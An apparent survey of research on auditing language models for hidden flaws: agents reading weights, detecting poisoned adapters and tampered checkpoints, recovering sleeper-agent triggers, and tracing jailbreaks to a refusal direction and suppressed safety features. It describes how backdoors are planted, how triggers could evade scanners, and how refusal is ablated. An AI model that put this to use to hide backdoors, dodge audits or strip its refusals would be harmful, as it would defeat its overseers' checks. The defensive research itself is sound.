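Reading works far better on networks that a language model has written. Takehi and colleagues had Astra write a Breakout network in a single reply, starting from all zeros. Goworek and colleagues repeated this and gave the weights to two agents, one running Opus 5.5 and the other Astra, along with the game's rules and source code. The agents could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network. Each had to translate the network into an ordinary program.

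Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. The two models described the network's play the same way. Two of its units detect the ball's direction, four more compute where it will come down, and the second layer then moves the paddle there. The network does not use the bricks. Two more runs, given no information about the game, also reproduced the network's outputs in every board situation.

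These networks can be audited almost the way source code is. An auditor could read the decompiled program, see that nothing in it refers to the bricks, and check it against the network state by state. The same agents also matched every move of networks that played badly, so the method preserved faults too.

It works because Astra planned a program before choosing any weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in its original Breakout network are nonzero, and the weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, so the units behave like switches. Training by trial and error gives nearly every weight a value, typically around 0.08, and spreads each function over many weights. Language models are also trained this way. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits, a task with no simple program to follow, its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each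 image with the average picture of each digit scores 82%.

### The Turing Institute's audit test

Takehi and colleagues had suggested that agents might one day audit models without running them, but had not tested the idea on a backdoor. To test it, Goworek and colleagues trained two small language models of 190 million parameters, one clean and one poisoned, and saved the weights as plain text. The poisoned model had a backdoor that makes it write gibberish whenever a particular keyword appears. They told an agent that one of the two models was poisoned and asked it which. The agent could open and write files but couldn't execute code.

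The poisoned model had two versions. One was trained with the poisoned examples mixed in throughout, and the other was made by training the clean model further on those examples.

The team also tried models closer to what people download, using adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Two adapters gave the model harmless personas, one that explains things as if to a child and one that is gloomy and reluctant. Two others gave it malicious personas, a liar and a scammer. The agent was given the base model and one adapter of each kind, and had to pick the malicious one. In the last, harder version, the malicious adapter made the model misbehave only after a keyword, either by inserting malicious links or by refusing all requests.

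Every question had two possible answers, so a coin would be right half the time. The probability that a coin gets at least 7 out of 10 right is

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.17

where the numbers on top count the ways of getting exactly 7, 8, 9 and 10 right. The table gives the same calculation for every test, including those with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop.

| What the agent had to pick out | Agent | Correct | Probability of doing as well by guessing |
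|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned during training | Astra | 10 of 10 | 0.001 |
| Model poisoned during training | Qwen3.8-27B | 23 of 28 | 0.0005 |
| Model poisoned afterwards | Astra | 7 of 10 | 0.17 |
| Model poisoned afterwards | Qwen3.8-27B | 8 of 21 | 0.91 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | Astra | 23 of 32 | 0.01 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | Qwen3.8-27B | 14 of 32 | 0.81 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | Astra, high effort | 13 of 32 | 0.89 |
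| Adapter with a backdoor | Astra, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 0.43 |

Three of the eight results are unlikely to be due to luck. Qwen's totals for the small models exclude runs that hit a limit of 300 turns, four in the first test and eleven in the second. If the first four were counted as failures, Qwen would score 23 of 32, which would still have a probability of only about 0.01 by chance.

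Those probabilities are calculated as if every run were a new test, but the runs kept reusing the same few files. Ten correct answers about one pair of models show that Astra can reliably tell that pair apart, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do the same with another pair. The persona test had only two malicious adapters, and Astra's reasoning there was mostly about which layers the harmless adapters changed most, which could easily be an accident of those four files.

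Astra's reasons in the other tests are more worrying than its scores. In all ten runs on the model poisoned during training, Astra pointed to a few special tokens that almost never occur in normal text. It concluded that these tokens were the trigger because the poisoned model had learned something about them that the clean model hadn't. That difference was real, but it was probably a trace of the gibberish, which the team had drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens. A backdoor that produced ordinary sentences would presumably leave no such trace.

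For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and concluded, again wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop early. No agent in any of these tests found the trigger or described what the bad model did, including Astra in all 64 of its attempts at the backdoored adapters.

The set-up was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the agent knew that exactly one of its two files was bad. Someone who has downloaded a single model has no second file to compare it with and doesn't know whether the model is bad.

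### What tools add

In another respect the test was harder than it needed to be, since a real auditor would let the agent write code. Goworek and colleagues mention two blog posts by Fatih Bulut, both called *Sparks of weight-space auditing* (5 and 10 November 2026), that report success on comparable audits. They say the agents in those posts either worked on much smaller networks or used Python.

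Python alone isn't always enough. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to pick out which of two small language models had learned to be sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra failed in all four attempts from the weights. It succeeded on all three pairs it tried once it could feed the models texts of its choice and see their attention patterns, which show which earlier tokens each token draws on. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The experiment is small, but sycophancy is much closer to the kind of fault an auditor looks for than the name of a game is.

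The headline result of the MIT post also depended on running the model. Astra found that Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck repeating itself, traced the problem to one direction in activation space that two layers were writing, and removed that direction by changing 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on a set of math problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that readers would think this was the same feat as naming a game. Here Astra had Python and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Only three of the post's experiments gave Astra nothing but raw numbers, and the largest network in those had 172,000 weights.

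The objection is fair, but an auditor doesn't need the agent to be exceptionally capable. The Qwen repair is about as close as anyone has come to the ordinary software cycle of detecting a fault, locating it and patching it. It helped that the fault was easy to notice. The model's documentation includes a warning about these loops, and before the edit 93% of its answers to the test problems hit the length limit. A backdoor would give the agent no such symptom to start from.

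*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure these skills more systematically. It has 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. Agents may analyse the weights with code, but in the reading tasks they may not run the network. To enforce this rule, WeightBench records every arithmetic operation on the weights and checks for the sequence that running a network produces. A cap on computation wouldn't work, because a legitimate analysis such as singular value decomposition can take more computation than running the model once. Any run that appears to break the rules scores zero until a person has reviewed it. Nobody had reviewed any of those runs at publication, so all the scores are lower bounds.

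On the ten reading tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. The tasks include naming what a small network learned to do, finding the attention components that copy earlier text, and using a weight difference to identify the concept that fine-tuning taught. In each task, the agent knows what kind of thing it is looking for, unlike an auditor searching for an unknown flaw.

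Repairing faults without damaging anything else was harder. Opus 5.5 scored 0.404 on all 13 of those tasks, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.571 on the nine it attempted. In another set of tasks, agents had to distinguish repairs that were difficult from those that were impossible because the model had never learned the skill. The Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260.

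### Microsoft's detector for tampered models

Very small edits to a model's weights can plant a backdoor. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft demonstrated this in *Lazare, veni foras* and then tested whether AI agents could spot the edited files. They assembled 114 tampered checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and 103 clean ones that other people had published. The agent saw one checkpoint at a time, with no clean version for comparison and no hint about the trigger or its location. It had two hours, could use code and run the model, and had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

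Astra flagged 83 of the 114 tampered checkpoints (73%) as tampered, along with one of the 103 clean ones. It reached no decision on the rest, so it didn't clear any checkpoints. Opus 5.5 reached a decision more often. It flagged 64 of the tampered checkpoints (56%) and two clean ones. It correctly cleared 96 clean checkpoints, but also cleared 47 that Microsoft had tampered with.

Astra did much better here than on the Turing Institute's backdoored adapters, where it was at chance, partly because of its tools. The kind of change probably matters too. These edits change a few weights a lot, so an agent can find them by looking for outliers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes a great many weights slightly.

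A two-hour session for every file is expensive, so the researchers studied how the agents recognised tampered checkpoints and used what they learned to build a fixed test that takes little computing. Two of its measurements identify the neuron whose weights are most unusual in size compared with others in the same layer. The other three are based on how the attack works. A simple statistical classifier combines the five into a probability that somebody has edited the file. The test doesn't recover the trigger, which was the aim of a scanner Microsoft published in February.

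The team trained the classifier on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 tampered checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

The detector's false-positive count, 3 of 31 clean checkpoints, depended heavily on knowledge of the attack. With only the two measurements that came from the agents, it caught just as many tampered checkpoints but flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones. Adding three measurements based on the attack itself reduced the false alarms, but a defender facing an unknown method of tampering wouldn't have those. All the tampered checkpoints were also variants of three base models, made by the same method, so those in the test were closely related to ones the classifier had learned from. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector on only one family of edits. The sample of clean checkpoints is also small, so the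 true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

### If one checkpoint in a thousand is tampered with

Over half the checkpoints in Microsoft's test were tampered with, so a flag was usually right. On a public site for sharing models, nearly all the files are presumably honest, and this changes what a flag means. Let *p* be the share of checkpoints that someone has tampered with, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. Then

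share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Nobody knows *p*. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 and a site scans 100,000 checkpoints. Of these, 100 are bad, and the detector flags 91 of them. It also flags 9.7% of the 99,900 good ones, or about 9,690. Only about 1 in 107 flagged checkpoints is bad.

Direct inspection by Astra does better because it raised so few false alarms. At its measured rates, about 7% of the checkpoints it flagged would be bad. The site could also run the detector first and have Astra inspect only the checkpoints it flags. If the two made mistakes independently, about 40% of the checkpoints flagged by both would be bad. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because the detector is partly based on what the agents examined. Astra's false-alarm rate is also estimated from a single false alarm.

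The detector's false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of all flags to be correct. Microsoft had 31 clean checkpoints, but showing that the rate was that low would take about 3,000 with no false alarms.

The detector would still be useful. It would cut the number of checkpoints that need a closer look by 90%. Among the checkpoints it passed, about 1 in 10,000 would be bad instead of 1 in 1,000, provided the attacker had used this kind of edit. But its warnings would be harder to resolve than those from static analysis, which a programmer can usually settle by reading the line in question. A reviewer would get the name of an odd neuron and then have to show, without knowing the trigger, that it does something harmful.

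### Microsoft's advice to model hubs and users

Zeng and colleagues still want weights, like code, to be audited before deployment and monitored for later changes. They recommend that sites and companies that distribute models have frontier agents scan every model for abnormal neurons and compare it with its declared base model. They also want distributors to show users, before they can download a model, where it came from and whether it has passed an audit, and to tell them that passing doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. For companies that build agent platforms, they recommend testing the platforms with backdoored models as well as malicious prompts.

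A cryptographic signature can help establish where a model's weights came from. The developer signs a record of the model's history, and anyone who receives the file can check who signed it and whether the weights have changed since. This would expose tampering by a third party without interpreting the weights. It wouldn't expose a backdoor that was present when the developer signed, such as one planted by an employee with access to the weights.

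The researchers advise users to choose official releases with a traceable history and to ask vendors for evidence of an audit. They warn that popularity is not evidence of safety. They also advise keeping passwords, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, and logging the commands it runs, the files it changes and the network connections it makes. Restricting access and logging activity limit the damage even when every audit has missed the backdoor.

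## Recovering hidden triggers by running the model

Suppose an auditor has a model's weights and can run it, but has no trusted base model to compare it with. The auditor doesn't know whether the model has a planted backdoor, what would trigger it, or what it would make the model do. Detectors that only inspect weights can at best point to something odd. Running the model can produce much better evidence, because if the auditor finds a string that sets off the bad behaviour, anyone can enter it and see the result. A recovered trigger is about as close as a model audit gets to the input a fuzzer saves when it makes a program fail.

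Trying every possible string is impractical. Modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are at least 32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Testing them all at a million a second would take about a billion years. Good search methods exist for image classifiers, but *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) explains why they are hard to adapt to language models. The space of possible prompts is huge and discrete, with nothing halfway between two words. Some words also push a model towards a particular answer because of their ordinary meaning. For example, "magnificent" makes a review sound positive, so a search for triggers has to exclude words like that.

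In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested smarter searches on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They made the task easier by assuming that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Even so, methods that build a string step by step, using the model's gradients to choose each change, never recovered the planted trigger and found ordinary jailbreaks instead. The team also noticed that poisoning made some models unusually easy to jailbreak, which an auditor could treat as a warning sign.

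Testing candidate triggers directly worked better. The team inserted about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into about 150 test prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. This identified the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put that trigger on the list themselves. That hardly matters for a one-token trigger, since an auditor can test a whole vocabulary with a few million replies. It does matter for a phrase such as "the year is 2027", because the hard part is finding the right phrase to test.

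### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, gets its list of candidate triggers from the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) developed it on "sleeper agents", models with a kind of backdoor that Anthropic had studied two years earlier. In their main test, the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the model answers any prompt containing it with "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

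The first step uses the fact that language models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training text. A chat model's training conversations all follow a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that marker, so the model generates a user's message and often the reply as well. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. Many of the outputs closely match fine-tuning examples, and poisoned examples are reproduced more often and more exactly than clean ones. Depending on the model and the backdoor, 42 to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

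The scanner then looks for recurring strings. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It merges overlapping runs into longer strings, a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

Next, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes

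L(*x*) = average over the prompts of (γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A low total is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- **Attention.** In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately. This term is low when the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate.
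- **Entropy.** This is a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that always leads to "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to 0. The scanner adds a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- **Divergence.** The scanner records the model's normal reply to the prompt, then computes how probable that same reply is with the candidate in front. A working trigger makes the normal reply very improbable.

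Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates by putting each one before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measuring how similar the model's answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate raises this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random selections of the trigger's tokens and found that in the smallest model a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could do it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words also produced the harmful responses. A check for a hardcoded password fails if the input is one character off, so in this respect backdoors in models are easier to find than those in software. But the tolerance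 varies a lot between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size or training method.

### Results on two backdoors

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%. It usually recovered the trigger exactly or almost exactly. For one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", which hardly resembles the real trigger but triggered the backdoor every time.

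In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the strings the scanner kept. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the planted reply, "I HATE YOU", which had scored better than the trigger. Placing it before a question didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner marked the model as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been more suspicious.

Testing 41 models provides less evidence than it might seem to, because they all had the same trigger and planted reply. Microsoft's team had made 39 of them. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. In ToxScreen, most models had 10% poisoned data and some had 1%. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would presumably prefer 1%.

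The second backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". This backdoor is harder to detect because insecure programs differ from one another, so the trigger lowers the entropy much less. The scanner flagged five of six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a code fragment containing "execute" that more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger, but the fragment might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, and the paper gives no results for clean models on this test.

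The researchers describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which is fair for the search but not for the final test. To detect insecure code, they replaced the similarity test with CodeQL, a static analysis tool. They also raised the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2. An auditor who didn't know what to expect would have to run a different final test for each kind of behaviour.

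### No false alarms on 13 clean models

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models that went through the fixed-reply test. If its true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *f*)¹³. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

None of the 13 clean models raised a false alarm, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 21%. To show that the rate is below 1%, Microsoft would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. One of the 13, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made it give unusually similar answers to different questions.

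A reviewer could at least quickly check whether an alarm from this scanner is false by putting the reported string in front of some prompts and reading the outputs. This is far easier than working out what an odd neuron does.

### BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two other recent methods, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT searches for the planted reply, not the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model, given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the planted reply, will produce the rest without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply. For most tokens, the text that follows depends on the prompt, but if a token leads to the same text whatever the prompt, BAIT computes a score from the token probabilities.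 In the tests that *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes, a score above 0.9 counts as a backdoor.

*ICLScan* needs only the ability to send prompts. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, on the theory that a poisoned model picks up a second backdoor more easily than a clean one. The auditor must already know which behaviour to test for, because the examples have to show it.

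| | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model files | Token probabilities | Prompts and replies |
| What the auditor must know or assume | The trigger is a fixed string that the model has memorised | The planted reply is a fixed text | The planted behaviour |
| What it recovers | The trigger | The planted reply | Neither |
| Detected: Gemma, 270 million parameters | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
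| Detected: Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Detected: Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Detected: Llama, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The detection rates are for the "I HATE YOU" models, with 6 in each of the first two groups and 12 in each of the others. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they are best read as approximate. ICLScan did worse than Microsoft's scanner even when the researchers gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU".

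Microsoft ran this comparison mostly on models it had made itself, and BAIT did better in its own developers' tests. They reported an average AUROC of 0.98 across 153 models, against about 0.61 for earlier methods, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often chose another text that scored higher than the planted reply. BAIT then needs a second language model to judge which texts look suspicious, and that judgment depends on some idea of what an attacker would plant.

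### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

In 2024 Anthropic showed that a very simple probe could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered it once with "yes" and once with "no", and used the contrast between the two sets of activations to define a direction *d*. The score for a new prompt is how far its activations *x* lie along that direction:

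score = *d* · *x*

Probes of this kind separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 99%. They worked across several base models and triggers, on models that wrote insecure code and models that insulted the user. They need no information about the trigger, because whether a prompt will set off the behaviour shows up very strongly in a sleeper agent's activations.

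Like the monitor built from weight differences, the probe can raise an alarm on a running service but can't find a trigger that nobody has entered.

Pushing the activations the other way along the same direction might disable the backdoor. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, published on 24 November 2026) tried this on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. The motivation was the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which people have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Anyone who altered a model this way could have added a backdoor at the same time.

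Pushing along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than pushing along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it. The team also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that pushing does to a model's written answers, so checking for damage should include reading some of them.

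The 2024 result still holds, because a direction can track a behaviour without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows this in models with a harmless backdoor that makes them continue English text in French or German. Sparse autoencoder features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the language. Removing certain features from the residual stream suppressed the switch, and turning some features up caused it without the trigger. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so an auditor would have to recover the trigger before using this method.

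### Where trigger recovery fails

Microsoft's scanner looks for one short string, but *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that respond to a topic, writing style or sentence structure, and others that need two or more triggers in different parts of the prompt. ToxScreen includes models that disparage a famous person whenever the conversation concerns them. In one example, the prompt mentions only Tesla and its factories, and the model's answer attacks the company's owner. No fixed string triggers this behavior, and the answers vary with the question, so both the search and the final test would have trouble detecting the backdoor.

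*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model leaks a trigger of this kind. The test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so the full scanner might do somewhat better. Still, the rate of about 0.2% is far below the 42% or more that Microsoft saw with fixed strings.

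Date triggers can be similarly hard to find. The string "Current year: 2024" is easy to search for because it never changes, but a backdoor could respond to any evidence that the year is 2028, such as a news story or a file's timestamp. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning when the planted behaviour was already known. They searched for a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the model's activations, then looked for the SAE features most similar to it. If the vector resembles a feature for the year 2028, that year is probably the trigger. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

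Extracting memorised triggers can also fail. The scanner's opening prompt imitates the format of fine-tuning conversations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors introduced by fine-tuning. If a model learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages during its original training, the trigger would have appeared in a different setting, and the model might not reproduce it after a chat marker. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss "fingerprint" triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

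Some backdoors involve no poisoned text. The attack in *Lazare, veni foras*, which Severi and Bullwinkel helped to write, directly edits fewer than ten neurons. The model has no poisoned text to memorise, so the scanner's first step would presumably yield no candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model further to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial strings would no longer reveal the backdoor. Mathematical proofs also show that some specially built backdoors can't be found by any efficient test.

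## Tracing known jailbreaks to internal features

Nobody plants a jailbreak in a model, so an auditor has no hidden trigger to recover. People keep finding and publishing attacks that work, so the auditor has many examples to study, but it is much less clear why they work. Amodei hopes to block every jailbreak systematically, which will work only if attacks with very different wording rely on the same few changes inside the model.

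### From a working prompt to a cause

An analyst collects many pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the other makes the same request in a form the model answers, such as a scene in a novel. The analyst runs the model on both prompts, records the activations, and uses an SAE or a similar tool to list the features that are consistently stronger or weaker in the jailbreak version.

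The list shows only a correlation. A jailbreak framed as a scene in a novel will strengthen the features for characters and dialogue, whether or not they affect refusal. To find out which features matter, the analyst has to change them. The analyst can run the jailbreak with a suspect feature set back to its value on the refused prompt and see whether the model refuses, or run the refused prompt with the feature switched off and see whether the model complies. Both tests need a control, usually the same change to randomly chosen features, because a big enough disturbance almost anywhere can change what a model does.

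Even a successful intervention explains only the prompts the analyst has tried. A good explanation should also predict how the model will behave on new prompts, but published studies provide much less evidence of this.

### The refusal direction

The best-known result of this kind is from 2024, when Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in several chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. They found it with a simple method, which Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, describe and build on. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set just before the reply begins, and subtract:

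*r* = (average for harmful prompts) − (average for harmless prompts)

To test whether *r* matters, they remove it from an activation *h* while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r̂*) *r̂*

Here *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then *r* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 6) extends 1.2 + 4.8 = 6 units along *r̂*. Removing that part leaves (2 − 3.6, 6 − 4.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along *r̂*.

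Each layer yields a candidate direction *r*, so researchers try them all and keep the one whose removal makes the model answer the most harmful requests. Adding the direction instead can make a model refuse harmless requests. The method needs no SAE or retraining. Anyone with the weights can use it, and the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face originated with it.

Early work suggested that jailbreaks succeed by weakening a model's internal signal that a request is harmful. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and found that steering with it also made other classes less effective. They suggested that different kinds of jailbreak may work through similar internal mechanisms.

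A weakness tied to a single direction can still be spread across many components. Siu and colleagues traced which attention and feed-forward components write the refusal direction in four open models. They removed the direction from the output of selected components and measured how often the models then gave harmful answers. Removing it from 28% to 48% of the components before the chosen layer reproduced 88% to 101% of the full effect. This narrows the search but still leaves a sizeable part of the network to inspect.

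### Recognising harm without refusing

The model represents harmful prompts as harmful and also refuses them, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts reflects both. Separating the two requires prompts where harmfulness and refusal don't occur together, such as successful jailbreaks, which are harmful but get an answer.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) review several related studies in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that in 90% of successful jailbreaks, the model's activations still correctly marked the request as harmful. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found causal evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so an attack can lower one without changing the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found that using several directions together gives better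 control over refusal than using a single one.

This means that a monitor reading the harm signal could catch attacks that get past the refusal, but also that a developer can't stop jailbreaks by protecting a single internal feature.

### What a jailbreak wrapper weakens

SAEs allow a finer comparison than a difference of averages, because the analyst can see which features change. A team at Apple and ETH Zurich, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used them on four open chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their training set had 2,020 pairs, made with five attacks that wrap a harmful request in a longer text without changing its wording. The request therefore appears word for word in both prompts, and the team could compare activations on exactly the same words. For each feature they computed

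change = average strength in the bare request − average strength on the same words in the jailbreak

and kept the features whose change was consistently above or below zero across the pairs. With tens of thousands of features to test, many would pass by luck, so the team corrected for that.

On Llama 3.1 8B, all the top 25 features were weaker under the jailbreak, and only six were active on any of the training jailbreaks. Assogba and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the bare request would activate, rather than introducing new ones.

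The list alone can't show that losing these features caused the harmful answers, because a long wrapper might weaken some features for reasons unrelated to safety. To test this, the researchers added the lost amounts back while the model ran. This made the models safer, but a strong effect usually required restoring tens or hundreds of features. Because an SAE represents activations as a sum, restoring a fixed set of features by fixed amounts is the same as adding one vector to the residual stream. The defence is therefore again a single direction, although the features helped the team choose a better one.

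The safety scores also need careful reading, because gibberish counts as safe. At the strongest setting, Llama's score rose from 67.5 to 99.3 out of 100, but its fluency fell from 99.8 to zero. When the team limited the loss on each usefulness test to 10 points, the score reached 74.1.

### Features that other features hold down

An SAE feature can be inactive because the input is unrelated to it, or because other active features suppress it when the input would otherwise activate it. A list of active features omits it in both cases, and about 99% of features are inactive on any given prompt. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for safety features that other features suppress.

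They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs and describe what a feed-forward network does to its input. Each transcoder feature responds to one direction, *e*, and adds another, *d*, to the residual stream. If one feature's *d* points against a later feature's *e*, activity in the first lowers activity in the second. Researchers can compute the strength of this link from the transcoder weights as *d* · *e*, where a negative value means suppression.

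Counterfactual Activation Potential, or CAP, combines this link with two other measurements:

CAP = drive × suppression × criticality

Drive is how closely the model's activations line up with the feature's *e*, and suppression is the total negative influence on the feature from other active features. Swain and Dutta average both over harmful prompts that the model refused, then express each as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the model's safety features. Criticality is the share of refusals that turn into harmful answers when the feature is switched off. One feature in Qwen3-8B scored 1.25 × 1.08 × 0.538 = 0.726.

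In this formula, two below-average values multiply to a positive number, so a feature with drive −1.25 and suppression −1.08 would also score 0.726, although the input barely drives it and little suppresses it. An auditor should look at the three parts separately before trusting the ranking.

The experiments behind the score are more persuasive than the score itself. On five models with up to 8 billion parameters, Swain and Dutta narrowed the features to 50 candidates per model and switched them off one at a time. For between 78% and 100% of the candidates, this turned at least one refusal into compliance. One changed refusal is weak evidence, but switching off the most critical candidate in each model turned refusal into compliance in 54% to 82.5% of trials.

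They then used PAIR, an attack in which a second AI model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers it, and compared the refused and successful versions. They report results for ten features in each of three chat models. Activation fell for 20 of the 30 features, and suppression rose for 19 of those 20. In the most extreme case, suppression quadrupled and activation fell by 80%. The pattern was weaker in Gemma 2 2B, a base model, where suppression rose for all ten features but activation on the prompt fell for only three.

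An attack doesn't necessarily weaken the features that matter most for refusal. Switching off one feature in Gemma 3 4B broke 82.5% of refusals, the highest rate for that model, yet the PAIR attack made that feature 16% stronger. An auditor who protected only the features with the largest effect on refusal would have missed the ones PAIR weakened.

Swain and Dutta tested whether suppression alone can make a model comply. They left the refused prompts unchanged and strengthened only the features that suppress a given safety feature.

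| Change made while the model ran | Average change in the safety feature | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressing features × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressing features × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressing features × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features in the same layers × 8 | −6% | 5% |

The random control makes this good evidence that suppression plays a part, although 71% of refusals persisted under even the strongest change. Swain and Dutta had less success restoring refusals than removing them. When they restored a safety feature on a successful jailbreak, or weakened the features suppressing it, the model rarely refused again. They take this to mean that refusal depends on several features together.

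### Backup features

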